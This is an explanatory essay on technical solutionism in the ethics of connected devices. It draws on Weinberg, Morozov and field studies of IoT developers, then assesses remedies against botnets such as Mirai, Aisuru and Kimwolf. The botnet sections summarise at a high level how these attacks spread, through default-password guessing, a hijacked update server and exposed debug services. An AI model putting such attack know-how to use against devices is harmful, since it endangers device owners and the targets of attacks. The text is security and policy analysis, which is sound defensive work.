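# Technical Solutionism in Ethics: Privacy and Security of Connected Devices as Engineering Tasks

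## What does it mean to treat an ethical problem as an engineering task?

Technical solutionism in ethics is the habit of treating a moral objection to a technology as a design fault that engineers can find and repair. It is common among makers of connected devices, which are everyday objects such as doorbells, thermostats, televisions and speakers that have sensors or controls and exchange data over a network. Together these devices are called the Internet of Things. When people object to what a device does in a home or a street, its maker often responds with encryption, a software update or a new privacy setting. Critics argue that these responses ignore the relationships, customs and differences of power around the device, and that much of the harm comes from these. Defenders reply that design choices can carry moral values and that some technical remedies work.

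### The device, and two kinds of risk

*Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a connected device by what it can do. Every device has at least one link to the physical world, through which it senses (measuring a temperature, a sound or an image), actuates (turning a lock, heating a coil or delivering a shock to a heart), or both. It also has at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A processor turns signals into data and commands into physical actions.

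A connected product is usually more than the device itself. Under NIST's definition, it can also include a hub, a phone app and a "backend", meaning a remote server. The server often belongs to the manufacturer, and Boeckl and colleagues warn that such cloud services may be able to access the device's data, or even control the device, for monitoring and maintenance. The owner of a connected lock may therefore share control of the front door with a company. Many devices are also "black boxes", meaning that their owners cannot see which outside services the devices contact.

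Security means protecting a device and its data from unauthorised use, so someone who guesses a camera's password breaches its security. Privacy can suffer even when everyone who handles the data has permission. Boeckl and colleagues describe a security risk as one involving an attacker, who exploits a weakness to read or alter data or disable the device. They trace privacy risk to "problematic data actions", in which an organisation processes personal information for its own authorised purposes and causes people trouble as a side effect. The two risks overlap when a thief steals personal data, but either can occur alone. An attacker who falsifies an industrial sensor's readings may wreck a plant without learning anything about anybody, and a building manager who uses automatic locks or lighting to steer people's movements creates a privacy risk without breaching security. NIST's *Relationship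 Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* states that controlling access to data helps to protect privacy but is not sufficient, because data processing can create privacy risks without any security incident.

### From an objection to a test

A smart speaker's microphone picks up sound in the room, and a processor checks it for a wake phrase. The speaker sends the words that follow the phrase to the maker's server, where software works out the request and returns an answer or sends a command to a lamp. Suppose the maker also sends a sample of the recordings to contract workers, who type out what they hear so that engineers can correct the software's mistakes. Owners learn of this and object that strangers have been listening to them at home.

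That objection has several parts, and people who share it may disagree about which matters most. Nobody told the owners that a person might hear them. Some recordings contain quarrels or a child's voice. Visitors had no say, since they neither bought the speaker nor accepted its terms. Some owners think the company has no right to use their kitchen conversations, however careful it is.

To turn the owners' complaint into work, the product team first writes a requirement, a statement of what the system must do. Here, the requirement is that only authorised staff may open recordings. It limits who can listen, which matters because otherwise any curious employee could browse the recordings. But it no longer mentions strangers. An authorised contractor is still a stranger to the family, and the maker decides who counts as authorised. The requirement also leaves out whether anyone should listen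 at all. In NIST's terms, the owners complained of a privacy problem, because authorised processing troubled them, but the team wrote a requirement that addresses a security problem.

The engineers then give each worker an account with fixed permissions, log every recording the worker opens, and add a delete button to the owner's app. These features keep the requirement in a form that a machine can enforce, and they give owners a power they did not have before. But they leave out visitors, who have no account and so no delete button, and who may not know that a recording exists. They also leave out timing, since an owner can delete a recording only after the speaker has made it, and perhaps after a contractor has heard it. Some of the work of protection has also moved from the company, which chose to collect the recordings, to the household, which must remember to delete them.

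The last step is a test. A tester logs in without the right permission and tries to open a recording, and the system must refuse. The tester then presses delete and searches the server for a remaining copy. This step covers only what can be checked with a yes or a no. Unless somebody writes a different test, it leaves out whether owners understand what happens to their speech, whether anyone finds the delete button, and whether the family still feels overheard. The system can pass every check while the same contractor listens to the same family's quarrel the next day.

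It would be unfair to call this careless, because a programmer cannot build "Strangers should not listen to us", and each narrowing made the work more definite. Much of the loss also came from one early choice. The team could have required that no person hears a recording without the owner's prior agreement, or that speech never leaves the device, and engineers can work on either. Other parts of the objection cannot be turned into engineering requirements. If an owner thinks the company should not want the recordings at all, only a decision about what the company does can address that.

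### Weinberg's technological fix

The case for deliberately making this kind of translation predates connected devices. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits Weinberg, a physicist who directed the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. The following year, Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) asked how far society could get round its social problems by reducing them to technological ones. By social engineering he meant using law, education and moral persuasion to change behaviour, though the phrase now more often means tricking people into giving up their passwords.

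Weinberg argues that a social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in a way that society finds unacceptable. Solving it requires persuading all of them to change, and people do not readily give up a present pleasure for a distant common good. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. In a lecture earlier the same year, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) added that success in engineering is easy to judge, since a bomb either goes off or does not. The smart speaker team likes a yes-or-no test for the same reason.

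Weinberg wanted governments to look for technologies that could remove a problem, or make it easier, without any change in attitudes. His examples vary a good deal in plausibility. With an intrauterine device, a woman makes one decision instead of the daily one that the contraceptive pill requires. Desalination gives Californians more water without requiring them to waste less of it. Safer cars protect people whom no campaign has persuaded to drive well. He also thought the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious appeals to love one's neighbour.

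He also acknowledged that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His example was the peace under the hydrogen bomb. He granted that society must in the end change itself, as the United States had begun to do when its Supreme Court ruled against segregation, and he answered the question in his title: "Technology will never replace social engineering." He claimed that the technological fix gives reformers more options and more time. Yet he proposed to steady his unstable peace with further technology, namely civil defence and cheap nuclear energy.

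Weinberg's observation that a neat solution often helps people focus on the problem it solves matters more for connected devices than any of the examples in his essay. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it, and he considered this effect helpful.

### Morozov's solutionism

Forty-seven years later, the writer Evgeny Morozov made much the same observation as a criticism. In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, he used "solutionism" to name the ideology that recasts complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He took the word from architecture and planning, and borrowed the design theorist Michael Dobbins's description of the solutionist as someone who reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked". Morozov objects to how solutionists define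 problems. Online course companies, for instance, can deliver facts to hundreds of thousands of students who grade one another's work. But if education means learning to think critically, he argues, those companies have solved a different problem and still call it education. He also argues that some of the "problems" are not problems at all, since inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are often good for people.

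In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, the transcript of a 2013 talk about the book, Morozov and Myers discuss BinCam, a household device similar to the smart speaker. Built by designers in Germany and Britain, it is a kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid that photographs the rubbish each time the lid closes. Paid online freelancers judge from the picture whether the household has recycled correctly, and the verdict is posted to the owner's Facebook profile, where friends compete for points. Limiting who sees the photographs would satisfy a householder who minds strangers looking through the rubbish. It would not address Morozov's complaint that people used to recycle because they thought it right, and the points replace that reason with a game. He fears that someone used to earning points will walk past litter that earns none, but he presents no measurements to support this conjecture.

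"Techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" have both become insults, and Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, try to make them usable again. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to change behaviour, and that leaves social norms as they are. One of their examples is enclosing open streetcars to prevent injuries to passengers who jumped on and off, instead of banning the practice and fining offenders. They describe solutionism as confidence that human reason can find ways past social obstacles, typically by changing norms a great deal. Techno-solutionism is the version that relies on technology and has high hopes for what science and engineering can transform. Electric cars that leave travel habits alone are therefore a techno-fix, while a plan to run a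 whole city on data is techno-solutionism. Techno-fixes also preserve the present political order, whereas techno-solutionists want a new one.

These definitions are deliberately neutral. Sætra and Selinger object that Morozov's use of "solutionism" includes a judgment of people's motives, when outsiders can rarely know those motives and self-interested people sometimes do good. They are right that applying either label to a proposal doesn't by itself refute it. But the neutral definition of techno-solutionism leaves out how people come to define a problem, which was Morozov's concern. By Sætra and Selinger's criteria, the speaker's delete button is simply a techno-fix, because nobody has to change their habits or norms. Morozov's criteria would still make the team solutionists, because they settled what the problem was while choosing something they could build. Both descriptions can be true,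 since one concerns the remedy and the other concerns how people arrived at it. Disputes over connected devices are usually about how to define the problem, so Morozov's sense of solutionism is more useful there.

### Three claims that critics run together

"That is just a technological fix" can mean that the remedy fails, that it works but creates new harm, or that it answers the wrong question. Weinberg heard all three objections from his critics, who said that technological fixes were temporary expedients, created new problems as they solved old ones, and did not get to the heart of the matter. Morozov sorts conservative objections to reform using a scheme from the social theorist Albert Hirschman, and admits to using all of them himself. The objections are that a reform may have no effect (futility), worsen the problem it was meant to solve (perversity), or endanger something people had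 already won (jeopardy). Futility is a claim of failure, jeopardy is a claim of new harm, and perversity is partly both. Morozov's point about how problems are defined is separate from these objections.

A critic who claims that a technical remedy fails must show that it does not do what it is meant to do. For example, a smart speaker's delete button might leave a copy in a backup, or contractors might save recordings outside the controlled system. Engineers accept this kind of criticism most readily because they can check it and often fix the problem. Deciding exactly when a technical measure counts as a success requires a separate test.

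A privacy feature can work as intended and still harm someone. To let an owner choose which recordings to delete, a smart speaker's app has to list them and play them back. The account holder can then hear what everyone else in the house has said to the speaker. Repeating a test that left those people out will not reveal the harm, so someone has to look at how the feature affects them.

The charge that a remedy answers the wrong question can hold even when the other two charges fail. If the controls work perfectly and nobody else is worse off, an owner who thought the company had no right to use kitchen conversations still has a complaint. Test results can't settle this dispute because it is about what the problem was. The charge is also easy to make, since a critic can always claim that the real problem lies elsewhere. It therefore needs separate evidence about who had the original problem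 and what became of it.

In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) present evidence that the purpose of the Dutch government's contact tracing app, the Coronamelder, changed while the plan for a smartphone app did not. The government announced the app in April 2020 because the staff who traced infections by hand could not keep up, and ministers and officials repeatedly said it would support them. By the app's release in October, the official problem was that manual tracing was too slow and missed contacts. The measure of success also changed. In April the health minister spoke of reaching 60 per cent of the population, but in September he declined to set a figure and said the country should start using the app and see how effective it was.

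The app had some success at its new purpose. Among people who received an alert from it and then asked for a test, 99.8 per cent had not yet heard from the manual tracers. That figure does not measure the tracers' workload, which the app was built to reduce. The Coronamelder also won praise as a model of ethical design, chiefly for its privacy and transparency. The expert panel that reviewed its ethics for the ministry had asked when a contact tracing app is effective, but not whether an app was the right solution.

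Siffels and Sharon accept that somebody has to define the problem, but they argue that officials did it badly, without weighing other definitions and remedies. This gives critics a firmer basis for saying that a solution answers the wrong question than their own opinion of what matters. However, the argument relies on a single case, which Siffels and Sharon chose because it fitted the idea so well. The overworked contact tracers also still needed help, and an app that did address their workload came out nine months after the Coronamelder.

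## Why do makers of connected devices reduce ethics to privacy and security?

Much of what researchers know about how device makers think about ethics comes from VIRT-EU, an EU-funded project on the values of people who build connected devices. Between 2016 and 2018, its researchers made more than 100 field visits to study developers at start-ups in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade. *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019) describes how they went to meetups and product showcases, interviewed developers, ran design workshops and followed an accelerator, a programme that coaches young companies and introduces them to investors. They then labelled passages of their notes by theme, in three rounds, to identify a few typical positions that developers take towards ethics.

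Developers connected "ethics" with "data" almost automatically, according to Powell, Ustek-Spilda and Lehuede (2018) in *Public communication of in-depth research*. They raised security and privacy so often that Ustek-Spilda, in *Ethics beyond Data*, wonders whether people in the field now equate ethics with the two. But the developers also had other worries when they talked about their work. Start-ups throw away hardware each time they improve a prototype. Many of them fail within two years, and their customers may then own a device that nobody repairs or updates. The developers saw these moral problems but seldom called them ethics.

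The London Internet of Things meetup, the largest such group in Europe, held nearly 90 meetings over ten years, and one of them covered ethics. Many more covered compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues (2019) note in their *Final Report* that VIRT-EU's researchers gave the only ethics talk themselves.

That number measures how often organisers used a word, though, and makes the group look narrower than it was. Sebastián Lehuedé, a member of the team who attended for more than a year, found programmers, designers, lawyers and academics there, and talks on subjects such as Brexit and intellectual property. Lehuedé argues that speakers who have to make sense to such a mixed audience learn to consider other points of view. Lehuedé also wrote in 2018 that the group had begun seven years earlier, so "ten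 years" is an overstatement.

### Waiting for somebody else

Developers who worried about the wider effects of their products tended to expect a remedy from elsewhere. *Peril v. Promise* (Ustek-Spilda, Shklovski and colleagues, 2019) describes three such expectations. Some developers said that technology will sort itself out. In their view, connected devices are risky because they are new, and a mature technology will come with technical solutions to its own privacy and security problems. This gives nobody anything to do while the technology matures. It also shares Weinberg's confidence in the technological fix but omits his warning that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another.

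Other developers said more regulation was needed, because a company that spends money on ethics falls behind rivals that spend it on the product. They thought the GDPR had made companies take privacy more seriously, but they expected the law always to lag behind the technology. Still others trusted conscious consumers and developers to push for ethical devices by refusing bad products, sharing designs openly or certifying good products. But a subcontractor or an unknown start-up has little power to change an industry, and developers who held this hope soon turned back to what consumers might do.

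Ustek-Spilda, Shklovski and their co-authors argue that all three expectations postpone the decision and shift responsibility to others. That seems right about the developers who were waiting for technology to mature, but rather harsh on those who wanted regulation. If each company gains by cutting corners, a conscientious developer has good reason to ask for a rule that binds all of them. But a developer waiting for a law still has to decide now whether, for example, a toy should contain a microphone.

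### Disengaged, Pragmatist and Idealist

Expectations about the future don't determine what a developer does at work. Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin distinguish three "action positions", each describing how free people think they are to act.

Developers in the Disengaged position ignore ethical questions that the law does not require them to address. The co-founder of a company that puts sensors into sportswear told the researchers that she would be interested in thinking about ethics, but that investors care only about actual products. Her company was in an accelerator and trying to raise money fast enough to survive until its next round of investment. The researchers found this attitude especially in companies funded by venture capitalists or other private investors. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, led developers in this position to discuss privacy, but as a matter of complying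 with the regulation.

Pragmatists take up ethics where it helps the business, for instance because customers want it or because it limits the company's liability. Several companies at a London showcase had decided to anonymise all their data so that the GDPR would no longer apply to it. A developer from one of them, an industrial start-up, said this spared the company from having to "do ethics". Anonymising data does protect people, since a thief who steals it learns much less about them. But the developer spoke as if a product that held no personal data raised no ethical questions. The researchers heard much more about how to anonymise data than about why anyone might want to.

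The chief executive of a company that sells solar-powered phone batteries to poor rural households expressed the same attitude more boldly. On its website, the company promised to close the "digital divide" and cited the United Nations' development goals. But the chief executive, whom the researchers call John, told them that he wanted to make money and had chosen India because it had so many rural customers. He thought an organisation could be a charity or a business but not both. His customers may still be better off with the batteries, and several developers said that social good as a by-product was better than nothing.

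Idealists put their own values first, and sometimes lose business as a result. Ustek-Spilda met one such developer in the Netherlands, who lost business because he refused to build facial recognition into his products when clients asked for it. He objected that companies add it to everything because people think it is cool. Another Idealist made tracking devices for wildlife conservation and worried that someone might adapt them to follow people.

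Many Idealists nonetheless proposed technical remedies, such as giving people their data back in personal "data boxes", redesigning networks so that no central company controls them, or using a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to stress the need for security. These proposals are more ambitious than a delete button, but they still treat the problem as one of who holds the data. The developer who turned down facial recognition instead asked whether his products should have that capability at all.

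Ustek-Spilda and colleagues don't say how many developers took each position, so the categories help explain how a developer reasons under pressure but can't show how common each kind of reasoning is. The positions are also not personality types, since some people held a steady job in an ordinary company while joining "disruptive" movements at meetups and online.

Some designers and developers set out their ideals in manifestos, most of them European. Ester Fritsch, Irina Shklovski and Rachel Douglas-Jones analysed these documents in *Calling for a Revolution* (2018), and the VIRT-EU team treats them as expressions of the Idealist position. The manifestos rule out the simplest explanation for reducing ethics to privacy and security, that developers have never thought about anything wider. But signing a manifesto commits a company to very little, and people who share its aims still have to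 agree on what to do.

*Echoes of Ethics across Europe* (Fritsch, 2021), a later doctoral thesis, argues that the form of an ethical initiative affects which problems can come up in it. One example is a 2019 gathering run by ThingsCon, a network of designers and developers, where participants tried to revive dead connected devices. Working on broken devices makes it hard to avoid asking what a maker owes its customers after it stops supporting a product, a question that a data protection checklist would not cover.

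### The Open IoT Mark

The Open IoT Mark began as an attempt to turn ideals like these into something a shopper could see on a box. It grew out of the Open Internet of Things Assembly (2012), a London meeting whose signatories believed that connected devices could bring insight and fun but also a "totalitarian control society". Five years later, two of the people behind that work, Alexandra Deschamps-Sonsino and Usman Haque, reconvened the community. *What does it take to make better connected products?* (2017), an organiser's post on the designswarm blog, said that fear, uncertainty and doubt were by then crippling the industry. Electronics-Lab reported that more than 60 people came to the June 2017 meeting and produced a 22-page document.

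The founders hoped that the Mark would show buyers that a device met ethical standards for handling personal data and for the sustainability of its materials. At an early meeting, one participant said that makers must not see human values as a burden and that they needed a "social contract". Others seemed to agree.

The VIRT-EU researchers watched five of the Mark's workshops over two years. Software developers, mostly white male engineers who were young to middle-aged, were the most vocal group and far outnumbered everyone else. They argued that companies would ignore any ethical discussion that did not centre on business concerns. They supported features such as security and resisted principles that could have undermined existing business practices. When the group chose its assessment criteria, the developers voted for a detailed checklist of actions over open questions that would have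 made companies think harder. "Doability" became the main test of a principle. At a meeting in May 2018, one developer said that ethical principles were pointless if nobody could follow them.

By July 2018 the group had replaced the Mark's entire privacy section, including its criteria, with what Ustek-Spilda and colleagues call the eight principles of the GDPR (lawyers usually count seven). Companies that sold connected devices to people in the EU already had to follow the regulation, so the new section added no requirements for them. At a meeting of the Mark that same month, the developer of the wildlife trackers said he feared that someone would adapt them to follow people. The GDPR governs whoever handles personal data, so it would bind a company that used the trackers on people, but it could not help him decide whether to sell them.

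There is a reasonable case for tick-boxes, given how the Mark was meant to work. *Reflections on June 2017 IOTMark event* (2017), a participant's account, proposed a loose set of requirements that any company could declare it met, with public documents to back up the claim. The #iotmark working document added that members of the public could report misuse. With no inspector, such a system depends on outsiders catching false claims, which is easier when the claims are specific. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to support a product for five years than to show that it doesn't respect its customers. An itemised list also helps founders who have no lawyer. The organisers had such people in mind, and invited founders of companies less than a year old to comment on the principles at an Open Internet of Things Certification Mark session.

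A lack of money also narrowed the project. Running a certification scheme would have cost far more than volunteers could provide, so the Mark became a free self-assessment tool called Better IoT. Shklovski and colleagues say the tool mainly measures the legal liability that follows from design decisions. Yet Better IoT kept principles on interoperability, openness and a product's whole lifecycle, and its organisers complain about devices that stop working when a service ends or that nobody can repair. The criticism that ethics was reduced to legal compliance therefore applies most strongly to the privacy section, where the group adopted the law's wording.

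The researchers also did more than observe. Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin are all listed as contributors to Better IoT, and VIRT-EU was designing its own ethics tools at the time. This gave them close access to the discussions but also a view about what the Mark should have become, and the developers who voted for the checklist might describe those meetings differently.

### The same habit in larger firms

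VIRT-EU studied small European companies, so its findings might only reflect a shortage of money and staff. A recent study gives some reason to doubt that. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 people who make cameras, speakers, locks and other household devices in China. They included product managers, engineers, designers, lawyers and marketers, and twenty of the 27 worked for companies with more than 500 employees.

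Most of these people treated users' privacy needs as a question of what the law requires. But teams interviewed users, or paid other firms to do so, to learn whether a device was useful and easy to operate. Privacy got little attention in testing, and some legal teams reviewed a device's privacy policy but did not always check that the device complied with it. One compliance engineer, whose team gave the final approval before launch, said the job was to define the minimum standard, not the upper limit. A designer thought the company's privacy training was there to protect the company.

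By their own account, makers were not indifferent to ethics. One hardware engineer said they would refuse to work on a product that risked infringing users' privacy, even if that meant a poor performance rating. A team that made a desk lamp with a camera found that most parents wanted to monitor their children constantly, but it put the children's privacy first and required a child's approval even for video calls. However, many interviewees said that senior managers, marketing departments or business units had more influence than product teams and favoured speed and sales. Customers added to the pressure, for example by complaining in the app store when one company required complex passwords for its cameras.

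The teams also heard least from the people who might have shown them ethical problems beyond privacy and security. Interviewees said they lacked the resources to do research with older people, children and domestic workers, and found it hard to recruit survivors of partner violence or win their trust. Requirements that come from the law and the device's buyers tend to leave such people out, even if everyone on the team would sympathise with them.

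He and colleagues rely on what people said about their own employers, and interviewees may have wanted to look conscientious. The researchers did not count how many people held each view. Developers in both Europe and China let the law define privacy, even though Chinese privacy law differs from the GDPR, notably in giving more weight to national security. Unlike concerns about electronic waste, legal requirements are already written, carry penalties if broken, and apply to competitors too, which makes them attractive to product teams.

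### What "doable" covers

Developers say that tight budgets and impatient investors limit them to the ethical concerns they can implement, and much of the evidence supports them. Ustek-Spilda heard that sensors made in the EU were more secure than Chinese ones but much more expensive, so a start-up that was only testing an idea might buy the cheaper part. Security alone can be too much for a small company. *RTFM* (2024), a review of nine platforms for building connected devices, found that suppliers provide basic security features but give limited guidance on using them. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), which tested a method for identifying how attackers might get into a device, notes that manufacturers often have no security experts and hire outside firms. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes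 small makers of security products whose compliance teams work from spreadsheets. Companies like these are unlikely to find time for an open-ended discussion of justice.

But developers use "doable" in two senses. Something may not be doable because a company lacks the money or skill to build it, such as a more secure sensor, or because the company could easily do it but would lose income. Leaving facial recognition out of a product takes no engineering, and the developer in the Netherlands lost business by doing so. Collecting less data is often cheap too, yet the start-ups that VIRT-EU studied widely believed that data with no present use might become valuable later. Developers often cited the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, whose maker, as they told it, had stored data about people's homes until another company offered to buy the data.

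Money, shared tools or better guidance would help a company that can't afford to build a protection, and critics should be slow to call its developers evasive. But more engineering help changes little when the protection would reduce a company's income. The larger Chinese firms had lawyers and engineers, yet business units still overruled their product teams. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues accept that developers often have good intentions, but argue that the pressures they work under shape what they think is possible. They suggest finding other ways to sustain a business, so that developers can aim for something besides market success.

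This accepts much of the developers' reply and shifts the criticism from the people who write the code to the people who fund it. It is harder to say how far the criticism should shift, because the evidence linking private investment to disengagement comes from field notes, and neither research team compared similar companies with different kinds of funding. Such a comparison would show whether founders who did not have to satisfy investors would ask wider questions or still rely on the checklist.

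## Which privacy and security problems do technical measures solve?

Product teams that limit ethics to what they can build are right that engineering solves some problems well. In *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, a 2008 *Nature* article, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a way to recognise those problems. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading, both of which researchers have studied for a long time. Vaccines have brought great progress against disease, but no method of teaching reading has produced compelling gains even over a century, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

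Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that a technology "must largely embody the cause-effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine contains most of what prevents measles, so vaccination works even in a health system they call notoriously dysfunctional. No product does the same for reading, because much of what helps a child to read comes from the teacher, the school and the home. Their second rule is that people must be able to judge the technology's effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, such as whether a disease disappears. Their third is that research money does most good when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, takes this to mean that fixes usually come from existing technologies and seldom from new breakthroughs.

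Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) call the rules a broad heuristic and suggest using them to screen technologies at one stage of a longer decision. Used that way, the rules help predict whether a remedy will work, but they don't show whether it addresses the right problem. Pielke's example is contraception, which some people see as a solution to unwanted pregnancy and others as an encouragement to immoral behaviour, although both groups can agree that it prevents pregnancy. Sarewitz and Nelson accept this limit themselves, and write that technological fixes offer "technical resolution" but no "moral absolution".

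### Default passwords and Mirai

A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the people behind the Mirai botnet of 2016 ran a company that offered to stop distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks it had itself launched. In a DDoS attack, thousands of devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users.

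*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how the botnet grew. An infected device picked internet addresses at random and tried to connect to Telnet, an old remote login service. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten combinations of user name and password from a built-in list of 62. Many combinations on the list were factory settings shared by every unit of a product. If one worked, the malware reported it and the device's address to a server. Another program then logged in, checked what kind of processor the device had, and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The newly infected device then began its own search.

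Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling in size every 76 minutes by the estimate in Cloudflare's research summary, *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports 200,000 to 300,000 infections at the end of September 2016, a peak of 600,000 at the end of November, and about 100,000 at the end of February 2017.

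Suppose a camera maker instead gives each unit a random password of eight lower-case letters, printed on a label underneath. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so a Mirai attack, which makes ten guesses, would have about a 1 in 21 billion chance of success. Reading one camera's label would also reveal nothing about another camera's password. These protections require the passwords to be random, because if the maker derives them from serial numbers, an attacker who works out the method can derive them too. They also assume that the password is the only way in and that the attacker doesn't already know it, as an abusive partner often does.

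Giving each device a unique password is an excellent fix by Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. A shared password allows one careless factory setting to lead to hundreds of thousands of infections, and unique passwords prevent this without asking owners to do anything. An inspector can check the measure by comparing two cameras, which helps to explain why several governments have banned shared factory passwords. It also uses existing technology, namely random numbers and printed labels. Mirai's decline in early 2017 is not evidence for the measure, though, because better passwords on new cameras did not protect the old ones in people's homes. The case for unique passwords rests on the mechanism, which is simple enough to be convincing without that evidence.

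### How later botnets get in

Attackers still break into connected devices by guessing passwords. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that reuses Mirai's attack code and turns devices into relays for other people's traffic. The security company Fortinet found that Evooo1Bot has been active since July 2026 and combines password guessing with attacks on known software flaws, the oldest catalogued in 2007 (*エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」*, ASCII.jp, 2026, in Japanese). A unique password would protect a camera with old software from the guessing but not from attacks on those flaws.

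The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 grew mainly by other routes. Aisuru controlled an estimated 300,000 devices in October 2025, according to security journalist Brian Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Most were home routers, cameras and video recorders with outdated software, factory settings or both. *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), by the Chinese security research team XLab, lists the flaws that Aisuru used to spread, three of which date from 2013.

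Aisuru grew most sharply after April 2025, when one of its operators broke into the server that Totolink, a router maker, used to distribute software updates and made it deliver a malicious script. Any Totolink router that updated itself could be infected, and Aisuru soon passed 100,000 devices. XLab got this account from an anonymous source and could not verify who the people were, but its own data fitted the account. A domain that the attackers registered on 25 April to deliver the malware climbed rapidly in a ranking of the world's most visited domains.

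Automatic updates are the standard remedy for old software flaws, but in this case they carried the infection. Better passwords on the routers would have made no difference. Digital signatures could have helped, because the maker signs each update with a secret key and the router refuses any update without a valid signature. An attacker who controls the server then can't install software, as long as the maker keeps the key out of their reach. Totolink's server no longer has the weakness, but XLab estimated afterwards that Aisuru still had about 300,000 devices.

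The operators of Kimwolf, Aisuru's counterpart for Android devices, got past home routers by exploiting residential proxies, services that let paying customers send their traffic through other people's home connections. Often those people have installed a phone app with the proxy hidden inside it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) explained in January that the proxy companies blocked requests to the addresses that devices use inside a home, but the attackers got around this by registering domain names that pointed to those addresses. Inside the home, they looked for cheap television boxes and digital photo frames whose makers had left a factory testing service, Android Debug Bridge, switched on. The service accepted commands from anyone on the same network without a password, so requiring unique passwords would not have helped. A visitor with an infected phone could expose the host's television box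 just by joining the Wi-Fi.

In *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, Synthient, the security start-up that tracked the Kimwolf botnet, puts its size above 2 million devices. Synthient also found that 67 per cent of the Android devices it examined through IPIDEA, the largest of these proxy services, would take commands without a login. IPIDEA closed the security hole on 28 December 2025. That slowed Kimwolf, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in March that several other botnets had since copied its method.

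This problem also has a simple technical remedy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that switching off the testing service, or restricting it to a USB cable, removes Kimwolf's main way in. But it is hard to find anyone to apply it. Synthient bought several of the most commonly infected boxes and found that they already contained malicious proxy software. Sellers often advertise such boxes as a way to watch subscription channels for free. A manufacturer that forgot to switch off a testing service may welcome advice, but advice is not enough for one that ships infected boxes, and Synthient tells owners to destroy such boxes. Owners have little reason to act, because the boxes still play films and the damage is done to other people.

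In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities went after the operators of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). U.S. authorities seized domains and servers that the operators used to send commands. Kimwolf's developers had already prepared for such seizures after earlier disruptions. Unit 42 found a version that could look up its command servers through a blockchain or fall back on Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

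Cloudflare (2026) reports that attacks above one terabit per second rose more than sixfold in the first half of 2026. *Aantal kleine DDoS-aanvallen stijgt, grote aanvallen nemen af* (2026), citing Cloudflare's figures, reports that they fell by almost 69 per cent in the third quarter. Cloudflare thinks the seizures may have contributed to the fall. But it is hard to say how much the seizures achieved, because attack traffic peaked a month after them, in April, and very short, small attacks tripled in the third quarter.

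Even the size of a botnet is uncertain. XLab and KrebsOnSecurity both put Aisuru at about 300,000 devices, while Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated between one and four million. Home connections change their internet addresses, so one device can be counted several times. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from Kimwolf's roughly 2 million devices, so judging a security measure by counting infected addresses could overstate the number of infected devices about sixfold.

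### Encryption and what traffic reveals

When a thermostat encrypts its messages to the maker's server, someone who intercepts them can't read them, and can't alter them without the server detecting the change. This protection works only if the keys stay secret and the thermostat checks that it is connected to the right server. The maker can still read whatever arrives, so encryption would not have kept the smart speaker's contractors from hearing the family's quarrel.

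Encryption also leaves visible where a message is going, when, and how large it is. *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017), by Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues, showed what an internet provider could learn from this. A home's devices usually share one public address, so the provider first sorts the traffic by the server it goes to. It then identifies each device, often from the domain name the device looks up. A lookup for a sleep monitor company's server, for example, suggests that somebody in the house owns a sleep monitor. The provider can then infer what people are doing from the rate of traffic. In the paper's tests, a camera sent more data when something moved in front of it, a smart switch when somebody turned it on or off, and a sleep monitor when its user went to bed or got up, so a few weeks of traffic would give the provider a fair record of that person's bedtimes.

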